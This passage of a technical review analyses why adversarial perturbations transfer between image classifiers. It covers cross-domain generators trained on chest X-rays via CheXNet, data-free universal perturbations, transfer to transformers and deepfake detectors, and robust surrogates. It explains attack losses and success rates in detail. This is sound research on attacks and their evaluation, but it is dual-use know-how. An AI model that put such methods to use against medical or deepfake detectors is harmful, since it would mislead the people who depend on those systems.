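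Most of the attacks used a surrogate, so the correlation concerns transfer, but it doesn't show that texture causes transfer. The measure combines the object's size with its texture, because a small object contributes few pixels to the sum. When Liang and colleagues tested the components separately, the object's area usually predicted success better than the texture intensity of the whole image. The edge filter also responds to contours and strong contrast, so the texture component partly measures shape.

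Liang and colleagues explain the result by distance to the decision boundary. A small or blurred object gives the network little evidence for the correct label, so less evidence for another label is enough to change the answer. This would hold whether the perturbation added textures, contours or any other pattern. Their success rate also counts every wrong label after the attack, even if the target model had already misclassified the photograph. Small, faint objects are probably more common among the photographs it had already misclassified, which would raise the success rate for such objects even if the perturbation had no effect.

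The measure compares photographs, while the texture explanation is about what networks share. A more direct experiment would change an object's texture but keep its size, outline and contrast the same, and use only versions that the target model classifies correctly with similar confidence. If transfer still depended on texture, distance to the decision boundary would be a much less likely explanation.

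### What a clean test would hold fixed

Co and colleagues' comparison of the ordinary ResNet-50 with the one trained on both collections comes closest to a clean test. The two networks have the same architecture and similar accuracy, and they were tested on the same perturbations from networks of other designs. But the second network was also trained on more varied images, which might make any network behave differently from VGG-19. A suitable control would be a network trained on equally varied images that still had informative textures, for example images with altered colours and viewpoints instead of altered surfaces.

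The test would need several networks of each kind with different random starting weights, since a difference between two individual networks could be due to chance. It should count only photographs that all of them classify correctly without a perturbation. It would also need structured patterns as a control, because resistance to plain noise poorly predicts resistance to patterns. In the tests with stripes, VGG-19 was less sensitive to noise than ResNet-50 but more sensitive to the stripes.

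An experiment would have to vary networks' reliance on texture separately from their reliance on local shape, using tests that weaken each cue by a similar amount. Training on stylized images may change both, because repainting a photograph can destroy small contours as well as surface texture. If transfer fell only when networks relied less on texture, that would strongly support the original explanation. If it also fell when networks relied less on small contours but just as much on texture, the broader explanation based on local patterns would fit better.

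## What the chest X-ray experiment shows

The chest X-ray experiment changed the images the attacker learned from, whereas the tests in the previous section changed either the target's reliance on texture or the pattern of the perturbation. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues tried to fool ImageNet classifiers without using any ImageNet photograph, label or classifier.

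### How the attack learns

As in Poursaeed and colleagues' method, a perturbation generator learns by attacking a frozen surrogate. The generator starts with random weights and has an architecture that other researchers had developed for style transfer. Training repeats four steps:

1. The generator receives an image x and outputs a new image, which may look nothing like x.
2. Wherever a pixel value differs from x by more than the budget, clipping brings it back to the limit. The result is the perturbed image x'.
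3. The surrogate scores both x and x'.
4. A loss compares the two sets of scores. Its gradient passes back through the surrogate to the generator, whose weights then change so that the loss rises.

The attacker needs no labels, because the surrogate's prediction for x can serve as the label y. The generator can therefore learn from images the surrogate was never meant to classify. For example, a pneumonia detector outputs a diagnosis even for a comic, and the generator learns to change that diagnosis.

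The loss in the fourth step is what Naseer and colleagues added to earlier generators. Let aₖ be the surrogate's score for class k on the original image, and a'ₖ its score on the perturbed one. The usual loss looks only at the perturbed image:

ordinary loss = −log( exp(a'ᵧ) / Σₖ exp(a'ₖ) )

The relativistic loss replaces each score with its change:

relativistic loss = −log( exp(a'ᵧ − aᵧ) / Σₖ exp(a'ₖ − aₖ) )

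The difference matters most at the start of training. Suppose the surrogate has 1,000 classes and gives the label y a probability of 99.9%. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the score for y is that probability minus 1, or −0.001, so the generator receives almost no signal. Under the relativistic loss, all the changes in score are still close to zero, so the fraction inside the logarithm is about 1/1,000 and the gradient is about −0.999, roughly a thousand times as large.

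The relativistic loss also spreads the attack over more classes. The ordinary loss mostly rewards raising the score of the closest competing class, such as another breed when the image shows a dog. The relativistic loss rewards raising a very low score just as much. It therefore favours patterns that disrupt scores across many classes, which may be why they transfer better. With a ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as the training images, the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121 and from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16.

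### A small effect at a small budget

For the X-ray test the surrogate was CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 that Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained to detect pneumonia using a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. One version has a single output, for pneumonia, and another has 14, one for each of 14 diseases. With a single score the relativistic loss would always be zero, so Naseer and colleagues presumably used something like the second version. They trained the generator on about 10,000 X-rays from the same collection and then applied it to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. These are the fooling rates, in per cent:

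| Budget | Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gaussian noise | 23.6 | 18.1 | 17.1 |
| 10 | Learned on X-rays | 40.8 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| 16 | Gaussian noise | 33.8 | 25.8 | 23.3 |
| 16 | Learned on X-rays | 62.1 | 34.5 | 31.8 |
| 32 | Gaussian noise | 61.1 | 47.2 | 39.9 |
| 32 | Learned on X-rays | 88.1 | 62.2 | 59.5 |

The paper describes the X-ray perturbations as transferring "much better" than noise. That is true of VGG-19, but at a budget of 10 the margin was only about four points on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The gap in accuracy is smaller still. ResNet-50's accuracy was 67.7% with the X-ray perturbations, only three points lower than with noise.

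Even this margin may be partly due to weak Gaussian noise in the control, since the paper does not report how much of the budget the noise used. In Co and colleagues' tests with stripes, full-strength noise at a budget of 12 typically fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than the X-ray perturbations did at 10, but it fooled VGG-19 only about half as often. So the X-ray perturbations almost certainly exploit something in VGG-19, but at a budget of 10 they could be affecting the other two networks little more than strong noise would.

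Two larger figures from the paper are easy to misread. The abstract mentions fooling rates of about 99% at a budget of 10 for attacks learned on paintings, cartoons or medical images, but rates that high come from generators trained on paintings or comics against ImageNet networks. For example, a generator trained on comics against VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 on 99.6% of images. The conclusion gives about 88% for X-rays and 72% for comics. Those generators were trained against CheXNet, but the budget was 32, at which noise alone fooled VGG-19 on 61% of images.

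### The surrogate mattered more than the images

Naseer and colleagues also trained generators on paintings and comics with CheXNet as the surrogate. At a budget of 10, the generators fooled ResNet-50 on 31.5% and 33.7% of images, compared with 22.0% for the one trained on X-rays. Paintings and comics have more texture than X-rays, so the ranking appears to support the idea that an attacker benefits from textured images.

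However, the collections also differed in size, with about 80,000 paintings and 50,000 comics but only 10,000 X-rays. Each generator went through its collection ten times, so the X-ray generator had an eighth as much training as the one for paintings. This probably held it back, since Naseer and colleagues found in another test that transfer to ordinary networks improved as training went on. The number of images cannot fully explain the results, because comics did better than paintings despite having fewer images. The X-ray generator was also at a disadvantage because it had learned only from grey images and then had to perturb colour photographs.

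At a budget of 32 the advantage of textured images disappeared on VGG-19, where X-rays reached 88.1%, paintings 87.1% and comics 87.9%. It remained on the other two networks.

Changing the surrogate had a much larger effect than changing the images. These fooling rates, in per cent, are all for a budget of 10:

| Surrogate | Images used to train the generator | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
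| CheXNet | X-rays | 40.8 | 20.5 |
| CheXNet | Paintings | 47.1 | 29.0 |
| CheXNet | Comics | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| ResNet-152 | Paintings | 85.9 | 75.2 |
| ResNet-152 | Comics | 88.8 | – |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet photographs | 93.3 | – |

Replacing X-rays with paintings added 6 to 9 points. Keeping the paintings and replacing CheXNet with a network trained on ImageNet added 39 points on VGG-19 and 46 on DenseNet-121. The surrogate therefore seems to account for most of a generated perturbation's transfer to ImageNet classifiers, so it is important to know what CheXNet had learned before the attack.

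### Had CheXNet already learned from ImageNet?

In the first version of the CheXNet paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues reported starting from random weights. In the second, they reported starting from the weights of a model trained on ImageNet and then training the whole network on X-rays. Naseer and colleagues do not say in their paper or its supplement which starting weights their copy of CheXNet had. Naseer's published code, *Pytorch Implementation of "Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations"* (2019), does not show this either, because it lists generators for four ImageNet networks and none for CheXNet.

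If CheXNet was initialized with ImageNet weights, the attack was not independent of ImageNet. CheXNet would have started with filters learned from 1.2 million photographs, including their textures, and training on X-rays might have left many of those filters nearly unchanged. The generator could then have learned textures such as fur and brick through CheXNet, even if the X-rays had no texture. If CheXNet's initial weights were random, its filters came from X-rays alone, and the transfer is much harder to explain by texture.

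Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) measured how much starting from ImageNet weights matters in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They trained DenseNet-121 and Inception v3 networks on three medical tasks, some from ImageNet weights and some from random weights, and attacked each network with perturbations computed on the others. One task used the same collection of X-rays as CheXNet. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

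The X-ray networks that started from ImageNet weights had an AUC of 0.78 before the attack. At a budget of about 2.5, perturbations from other X-ray networks lowered it as follows:

| Starting weights of the surrogate | Same architecture as the target | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Pretraining both the surrogate and the target on ImageNet roughly doubled the drop in AUC when the two had the same architecture, and increased it by about half when their architectures differed. Perturbations computed on randomly initialised surrogates were still effective. When Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the pixels of these perturbations, the AUC stayed at its original value, so simply disturbing the image does not explain the drops.

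The effect of ImageNet weights on attack transfer depended on the task. On photographs of the retina, starting from ImageNet weights raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.94, but it also made networks so vulnerable that attacks between networks of the same architecture reduced the AUC to zero. On slides of lymph-node tissue, ImageNet weights did not improve the AUC, and networks that started from random weights were more vulnerable. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that a network keeps more of what it learned from ImageNet when that knowledge helps with the new task. On X-rays, ImageNet weights raised the AUC only from 0.75 to 0.78, so CheXNet may have kept some of its ImageNet features and lost others.

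These experiments concern attacks on medical networks, while Naseer and colleagues' targets were ordinary ImageNet classifiers. But the importance of architecture suggests a way to check the 2019 figures. CheXNet and one of the targets were both DenseNet-121s, so if CheXNet had started from ImageNet weights and stayed close to them, its perturbations should have been particularly effective on that target. They fooled it less often than the other two targets at every budget. The DenseNet-121 target was also the least sensitive to noise, but even the difference between how often the perturbations and noise fooled it was no larger than for ResNet-50 at a budget of 10, and only somewhat larger at 32. This is evidence against CheXNet still being nearly the same network as the ImageNet DenseNet-121, though it could still have kept general filters that all ImageNet networks share.

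### How smooth images can produce a textured perturbation

A perturbation need not get its texture from the source images, because the surrogate's filters can supply it.

A filter that multiplies four neighbouring pixel values by 1, −1, 1 and −1 and adds the results has a response of 0 on a smooth grey area where every value is 100. The gradient of this response with respect to the pixels equals the filter's weights for any image. If each pixel value can change by at most 10, the change that raises the response most is +10, −10, +10, −10, which brings it to 40. Continuing this pattern across the image gives it a striped texture it didn't have before. Because a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, the stripes raise the response at every second position.

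In a deep network the image still has some influence, because it determines which filters are active and so which ones the gradient can reach, but the size of that influence remains to be established.

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) gave VGG-19 a photograph alone, a perturbation alone, and the two added together, and recorded the network's scores for all 1,000 classes. They calculated how strongly the scores for the sum correlated with those for each part. When the perturbation was moderate Gaussian noise, the correlation with the photograph's scores was 0.91. When it was a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion", that correlation fell almost to zero, and the correlation with the perturbation's scores was much higher. The scores for the sum therefore depended mainly on the universal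 perturbation, and the photograph affected them roughly as background noise would.

If photographs are only background, almost any should work for computing the perturbation. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested this for eight chosen labels using photographs from ImageNet, two object-detection datasets (COCO and VOC) and a scene dataset (Places365). The average fooling rate on GoogLeNet was 77.7% with ImageNet photographs and between 76.4% and 76.8% with the others. With each of the four datasets, the perturbation produced the chosen label on 59% to 60% of images.

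The images still mattered to some extent, since white images and Gaussian noise both gave worse results. All four collections consist of richly detailed colour photographs, so the experiment shows that it hardly matters which photographs an attacker uses, but not that smooth images would work as well.

The finding is also specific to universal perturbations. When the researchers computed a separate perturbation for each photograph, the photograph dominated the scores, and the network responded to the perturbation alone as it would to noise. Naseer and colleagues' generator also produces a different perturbation for each image, but there are signs that it adds much the same features every time. In the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019), one reviewer pointed out that the paper's perturbed examples were all labeled "jigsaw puzzle" and asked what features could transfer from one kind of image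 to another. Naseer and colleagues observed that their generators converged on strong local patterns during training, and that these patterns transferred better to ordinary networks. Small interlocking shapes repeated across a photograph would fit both observations, and could count as either texture or local shape.

Those observations come from surrogates trained on ImageNet. The paper shows many photographs perturbed by such generators but does not identify any as coming from CheXNet, so readers cannot tell whether the X-ray perturbations were textured.

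### Perturbations learned from no images

An attack that uses no images has no image texture to copy. Such attacks optimise a pattern to activate the surrogate's layers as strongly as possible. Fast Feature Fool, an early example, used VGG-16 as the surrogate and fooled ResNet-152 on only 28% of images at a perturbation budget of 10 in Naseer and colleagues' comparison.

By 2025 such attacks were much stronger. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son) uses the unfinished perturbation as a substitute for photographs. The method takes samples from the developing pattern, then rotates, rescales and shuffles them and uses them to improve the pattern. With the same surrogate, target and budget as Fast Feature Fool, it reached 74%.

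One of their surrogates was a DenseNet-121, the architecture of CheXNet, which allows a rough comparison with the X-ray experiment. All the fooling rates are for a budget of 10, in per cent:

| DenseNet-121 surrogate trained for | Images used to learn the perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (CheXNet) | X-rays | 40.8 | 22.0 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXNet) | Comics | 48.5 | 33.7 |
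| ImageNet | None | 69.9 | 53.0 |

An attack trained on no images with an ImageNet surrogate worked better than one trained on 50,000 comics with CheXNet. The two methods were developed six years apart, so the surrogate may not explain the whole gap. Lee and colleagues also chose some settings by testing on 1,000 ImageNet images, although they did not train the perturbation on them. Even so, a network's weights contain enough information to build a perturbation that transfers. Smooth source images don't prevent transfer if the surrogate was trained on photographs.

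This way of computing perturbations has limits, particularly with transformers. A pattern computed on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, fooled that network on 87% of images but fooled DeiT3, a transformer, on only 14%. A pattern computed on DeiT3 fooled DeiT3 itself on only 10%. Lee and colleagues think this is because the method was designed for convolutional networks.

Strong universal perturbations can also fool a target model without making it predict the intended class. In tests by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, a "sea lion" perturbation computed on VGG-16 using COCO photographs fooled ResNet-152 on 37% of images but almost never made it predict "sea lion". On VGG-19, which is closely related to VGG-16, the perturbation fooled the model on 83% of images and produced the label "sea lion" on 14%. These results suggest that transfer depends more on general local patterns than on classifiers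 mistaking one object's texture for another's.

### Surrogates trained on comics alone

The opposite test uses surrogates that were not trained on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022) trained surrogates from random weights, without labels or a classifier, on about 50,000 comics, 79,000 paintings or 40,000 COCO photographs.

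Each surrogate was an autoencoder, a network that takes an image and outputs a reconstruction of it. A network with this task can learn simply to copy its input, so the researchers made the task harder. They rotated each image or cut it into squares and shuffled them, added a small perturbation that made the reconstruction worse, and trained the network to restore the original. To attack a photograph, they computed the perturbation that most increased the error in its reconstruction. These are the average accuracies of ImageNet classifiers under the attack, in per cent, at a budget of about 20. The earlier method also used autoencoders but left out the small perturbations during training:

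| Training images (rotated) | Convolutional networks, earlier method | Convolutional networks, new method | Transformers, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 38.5 | 35.7 | 46.4 |
| Paintings | 36.8 | 30.5 | 42.0 |
| Comics | 62.5 | 39.2 | 53.0 |

At the same budget, the comics surrogate did 23 points more damage with the new training, so the pattern of the perturbation must matter, not just its size. Gaussian noise provides a rough comparison. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, it left three target networks with an average accuracy of 46% at a budget of 32. The comics surrogate left a different set of convolutional networks with 39% at a smaller budget. The photographs also differed, so this comparison cannot replace a proper control.

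An attacker does not need a surrogate trained on ImageNet, or even one that can classify. The attacker does not need photographs either, since the paintings worked better than COCO. An autoencoder learns no labels, so the transfer is hard to explain if the surrogate and the target must share features that predict ImageNet labels. It is easier to explain if networks trained on very different pictures learn similar detectors for edges and small repeated patterns, as in the fourth explanation. Useful but fragile features could still be involved if a network that restores images also learns some of the patterns that predict labels.

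The result does not refute the texture explanation, because comics contain hatching, printed dots and dense outlines, and paintings contain brushwork. Malik and colleagues trained the surrogate without ImageNet but kept detailed source images. X-rays might allow a test without ImageNet or detailed source images.

### From ImageNet to other kinds of image

If attacks transfer between kinds of image because of general local patterns, they should also transfer from ImageNet to other kinds of image. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) called the transfer of the X-ray attack "moderate" and argued that an attacker would do better to learn from ImageNet, which is large and has many trained networks available. They trained generators on ImageNet and used them to attack classifiers for seven other image datasets.

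Their generator does not try to change the surrogate's final answer, since the list of ImageNet labels means nothing to a classifier of cars or house numbers. Instead, it makes a middle layer's representation of the perturbed image as different as possible from that of the original, as measured by the cosine between them. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10, this reduced the accuracy of classifiers on four of the collections as follows, in per cent:

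| Target's images | No attack | Naseer and colleagues' method | *Beyond ImageNet Attack* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 93.8 | 66.4 | 57.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 74.3 | 32.4 | 22.5 |
| STL-10 (larger pictures, 10 classes) | 77.6 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.0 | 92.2 | 90.4 |

Attacking the middle layer worked better than attacking the final scores in all four cases. Like Huang and colleagues' results, this supports the fourth explanation. Randomly varying the brightness and contrast of the images during training strengthened the attack further, reducing accuracy to 52.8% on CIFAR-10 and 88.0% on house numbers.

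Texture alone cannot explain the differences between collections. It could explain why the classifier for house numbers was resistant, since a digit's identity depends on the shape of a few thick strokes, which a faint pattern can hardly hide, and the classifier therefore has little reason to use texture. But the classifier for STL-10, which contains ordinary pictures of animals and vehicles, was almost as resistant. The comparison also lacks a noise control to show how sensitive each classifier is to any disturbance.

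The other three collections contain birds, cars and aircraft, with classes that differ only in detail, as two models of car do. On these, the new generators beat the best earlier attacks by up to 26 points on average. That result would be expected if the perturbations mainly disrupt fine local detail. However, researchers often start such classifiers from ImageNet weights. If these did, the uncertainty about CheXNet applies to them too, because the attack would be moving between two networks that had both learned from ImageNet.

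None of the seven collections is medical. A true reverse of the 2019 experiment would be to learn perturbations from photographs and test them on X-ray classifiers, some trained from ImageNet weights and some from random ones. If X-ray and photograph classifiers share features because the X-ray classifiers retain them from ImageNet, the classifiers that started with ImageNet weights should be much easier to fool.

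### The experiment that would decide

The attacks described so far differ in whether the surrogate had learned from ImageNet and in whether the source images contained much texture. Both differences matter for the texture explanation.

| | Detailed source images | Smooth source images, or none |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on ImageNet | Strong transfer (paintings and comics with ResNet-152) | Strong transfer between convolutional networks (Lee and colleagues, no images) |
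| Surrogate without ImageNet | Clear transfer at a budget of about 20 (Malik and colleagues) | X-rays with CheXNet, but only if it started from random weights |

Only the last combination would challenge the texture explanation, because neither the surrogate nor the images could supply the textures of photographs.

A better experiment than the one from 2019 would train several DenseNet-121s on X-rays starting from different random weights, and several more starting from ImageNet weights. It would also include a few untrained networks with random weights, because a convolutional architecture might by itself favour patterns that disturb other convolutional networks. Each network would then serve as the surrogate for training three generators, one on 10,000 X-rays, one on 10,000 paintings and one on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, all for the same number of steps.

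The photographs would come in three versions: unaltered, grey, and grey smoothed with a filter that keeps strong edges. If X-rays did worse than the unaltered photographs but as well as the smoothed grey ones, the likely reason would be their lack of colour or texture. If they did worse than all three versions, something else about X-rays would have to explain it.

The control would be each perturbation with its pixels shuffled, as in Bortsova and colleagues' tests. At a budget of 10, X-ray perturbations from the randomly initialised surrogates would have to work clearly better than their shuffled versions on several ImageNet classifiers, not only on VGG-19. If only perturbations from the surrogates with ImageNet weights passed this test, there would be no puzzle, because the textures could have come from ImageNet through those weights.

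If the randomly initialised surrogates also passed, the textures of photographs would not be necessary for learning a transferable attack. The perturbations might still work by disturbing texture in the target, as stripes and Perlin noise may do. The experimenters could check this by testing them on the ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained on both ordinary and stylized photographs. If the perturbations fooled both equally often, texture would not explain why they transfer, and the networks would have to share some other weakness that an attack can learn to exploit from X-rays alone.

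## Which models fool which: architecture, training data and robust training

In the X-ray experiment, changing the surrogate altered the transfer rate far more than changing the images did. But all three targets were convolutional networks, so the experiment provides little evidence about other designs. Testing many pairs of models is another way to compare the four explanations, because those explanations lead to different predictions about which surrogates fool which targets.

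### From convolutional networks to transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them, while a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. Early results suggested that the two kinds of network had few weaknesses in common. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), Shao and colleagues found that transformers resisted transferred attacks better than convolutional networks did, especially when the surrogate was convolutional. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the strongest existing attack tested in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* made VGG-16 give a chosen label on 40.0% of images, but ViT on only 3.9%. The paper interpreted this gap as a sign that the two kinds of network learn largely different features.

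Later attacks undermine that conclusion. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). These are average success rates, in per cent, at a budget of 16, leaving out the surrogates themselves:

| Surrogate | Attack | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
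| ResNet-50 | Sign method, ten steps | 29 | 12 |
| ResNet-50 | The same with momentum | 50 | 23 |
| All four convolutional networks | Momentum | – | 54 |
| ResNet-50 | MEF | 94 | 82 |
| ResNet-50 | OPS | 99 | 95 |
| ViT | TGR | 69 | 69 |
| ViT | LL2S | 84 | 86 |

Momentum carries part of each step into the next. MEF looks for broad regions of high loss, and OPS adds random changes during the computation. TGR and LL2S are designed for transformers. TGR reduces extreme gradients inside the network, and LL2S randomly varies parts of the network's computation.

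With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the gap in success rate between convolutional and transformer targets shrinks from 27 points for the momentum attack to 4 for OPS. Success rates this close to 100% leave little room for a gap, so the failure rates are more informative. OPS failed on 1.2% of the images for VGG-16 and 9.4% for ViT. Architecture still matters, but the low success rates of 2021 were due more to weak attacks than to a lack of shared vulnerabilities.

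The same is true when the attacker wants a particular label. In the benchmark, the method that had achieved 3.9% on ViT in 2021 scored 2.4%. L2T, which learns what transformations to apply to the image at each step, scored 41.5% with the same surrogate and budget.

Transformers also differ in how easily perturbations from a convolutional network fool them. MEF perturbations from ResNet-50 succeeded on 68% of images against ViT, but on 88% against Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, and 89% against Visformer, which combines attention with convolutions. Convolutional surrogates seem to fool transformers more easily when the transformers process images more locally, although three networks are too few to establish this. The generator that Naseer and colleagues introduced in 2019 had a much larger gap between targets, with success on 99% of images against the convolutional VGG-16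 and 38% against ViT.

Perturbations computed on ViT worked about as well on convolutional networks as on other transformers. One attack, ATA, fooled VGG-16 on 87% of images but Swin on only 8%. If transfer depended only on architectural similarity, perturbations from ViT should have worked better on other transformers. The benchmark used different attacks on ResNet-50 and ViT, so we can't tell from its results whether perturbations transfer more easily from ResNet-50 to ViT than from ViT to ResNet-50.

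### Transfer has a direction

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, used the same attack on every surrogate. They computed perturbations on four small ImageNet networks at a budget of 16 and tried them on eight larger ones, using 2,000 validation images. These are the accuracies of four of the targets, in per cent, so a lower number means stronger transfer:

| Target | No attack | From DenseNet-121 | From EfficientNet-B0 | From MobileNetV2 | From ViT-Tiny |
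|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 | 75 | 8 | 15 | 27 | 34 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 73 | 19 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 84 | 47 | 39 | 60 | 59 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84 | 53 | 44 | 60 | 34 |

Attacks transfer better when the surrogate resembles the target. DenseNet-121 was the best surrogate for the larger DenseNet, and ViT-Tiny for the larger ViT, but EfficientNet-B0 was the best for the other six targets. MobileNetV2 was a poor surrogate even for MobileNetV3, which Awad and colleagues attribute to MobileNetV3 having more in common with EfficientNet. Robustness also varied by target, with EfficientNetV2-L keeping more of its accuracy than MobileNetV3-Large whichever surrogate the attacker used.

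Awad and colleagues also used adversarially trained versions of all these networks, which had learned to resist perturbations with a budget of 2. These are the average accuracies over all surrogates and targets, in per cent:

| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78 | 64 |
| Ordinary | 33 | 48 |
| Adversarially trained | 27 | 13 |

Perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by 52 points, while perturbations from ordinary surrogates lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by only 16. Similarity between the two groups of networks can't explain this difference by itself, because it is the same in both directions. The geometric explanation can account for the difference because the rise in the target's loss also depends on the size of the target's gradient, which adversarial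 training reduces.

Perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates reduced accuracy by about the same amount in adversarially trained targets as in ordinary ones. The researchers were most struck by the attacks from one adversarially trained network on another, which left an accuracy of only 13%, but the accuracy of those targets was already 14 points lower than that of the ordinary ones before the attack.

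Transfer between two models can be stronger in one direction than the other, which also limits how well an attacker or tester can choose surrogates by similarity. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose testing a model with perturbations from some surrogates that resemble it and some that don't. They would measure resemblance with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same set of images. Scores range from 0 to 1, and most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. Cox and Bunzel don't test the proposal experimentally. The CKA score is the same whichever network is the surrogate, so it could predict at most part of the pattern in Awad and colleagues' results.

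### Sixty deepfake detectors

Ordinary ImageNet networks usually differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what kind of similarity helps. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated the factors by training their own networks. A deepfake detector classifies a picture of a face as real or manipulated. The researchers trained one detector for every combination of three factors:

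- **Backbone**, the basic architecture: three convolutional networks and three transformers.
- **Pretraining**, the task the network learned first: ImageNet classification or face recognition.
- **Training data**, the manipulated pictures: swapped faces, altered expressions and movements, entirely synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four kinds.

This produced 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 detectors and 60 × 59 = 3,540 pairs of a surrogate and a different target. For each detector, the researchers perturbed 2,000 manipulated pictures at a budget of 8 to make the detector classify them as real. They used two attacks: AutoAttack, which runs several algorithms, and CW-EOT, which searches for a perturbation that still works when the picture is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or made noisy.

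Both attacks fooled the surrogate itself on more than 99% of the pictures on average. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded on 7.2% and CW-EOT on 19.5%, counting only pictures that the target had first classified correctly. The researchers then compared pairs that shared a factor with pairs that did not, while holding other relevant factors fixed. These are the increases in the success rate, in percentage points:

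| What the surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| The same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| The same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| The same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Both convolutional or both transformers, with different backbones | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The most important factor depended on the attack. It was the backbone for AutoAttack, and the pretraining, closely followed by the training data, for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks with the same backbone respond to small changes in similar ways, and that networks trained on the same data learn similar representations or fragile features. They did not measure gradients or representations, so the experiment shows which shared factors help attacks transfer but not how.

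The difference may arise because AutoAttack exploits fine details of the surrogate that only a network with the same design is likely to share. The random changes in CW-EOT would remove many of those details and leave patterns that the networks learned from their data. This agrees with the ImageNet benchmark, in which attacks that vary the image transfer much better between architectures.

The result most relevant to ImageNet classifiers is that two detectors with different training data were still more likely to share weaknesses if both had been pretrained on ImageNet or both on face recognition. Standard ImageNet classifiers are all trained on the same photographs and labels, so they share the factors that mattered most under CW-EOT, which could be why perturbations transfer so easily between them. If CheXNet started from ImageNet weights, the result also makes it more plausible that those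 weights explain its transfer to ImageNet classifiers.

The effect sizes probably do not carry over to ImageNet models, because the detectors choose between only two answers and every attack pushed them from "manipulated" to "real". The researchers also trained only one detector for each combination, so some differences could be due to chance.

Average transfer also understates what an attacker with many surrogates could do. Mamede and colleagues excluded surrogates with the same backbone as the target and those whose training data contained all of the target's manipulated pictures. At least one perturbation from the remaining surrogates fooled the target 64.5% of the time on average. Reaching that rate takes 60 or 80 attempts per picture, and the attacker would need to know which one had worked. The surrogates could also have the same pretraining as the target, so the result does not show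 that detectors with nothing in common share weaknesses.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training is a useful test for the explanations because it changes what a network learns without changing its architecture or its original photographs. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* compared ResNet-50 surrogates trained to resist perturbations of different Euclidean lengths, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1. A length of 0.1 is tiny: spread evenly over the image, it changes each value by about 0.07 on the scale of 0 to 255. The following figures show how often four targets gave the label the attacker wanted, in per cent, at an attack budget of 16:

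| Length resisted by the surrogate | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0 | 77.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 84.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

A little adversarial training of the surrogate improved transfer to every target, but more of it reduced transfer to the convolutional networks while further improving transfer to ViT and CLIP. Perturbations made on ordinary surrogates hardly ever caused adversarially trained targets to give the chosen label, and success against these targets rose with the surrogate's robustness.

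Awad and colleagues, who counted any wrong label as a success, found a similar pattern. The adversarially trained surrogate was more effective than its ordinary counterpart in 27 of the 32 pairs with an ordinary target. Three of the five exceptions paired models from the same family, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, and a fourth paired EfficientNet-B0 with the related MobileNetV3. An ordinary surrogate may therefore work better when it shares many peculiarities with the target, while a robust one is safer when the attacker does not know the target's design.

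This is a problem for the simplest version of the texture explanation, in which transfer requires both networks to rely on texture. If that were true, strong adversarial training should make a network a worse surrogate for ordinary targets, because it made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to texture in Kim and colleagues' tests. Co and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylized photographs was a better surrogate than an ordinary ResNet-50. However, Awad and colleagues did not measure how much their networks relied on texture.

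### Why would robustness help an attacker?

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* argues that slight adversarial training improves transfer because it makes a network drop features that few other models use and keep those that many do. On this view, heavy adversarial training also removes fragile features that ordinary target models depend on, so transfer falls again.

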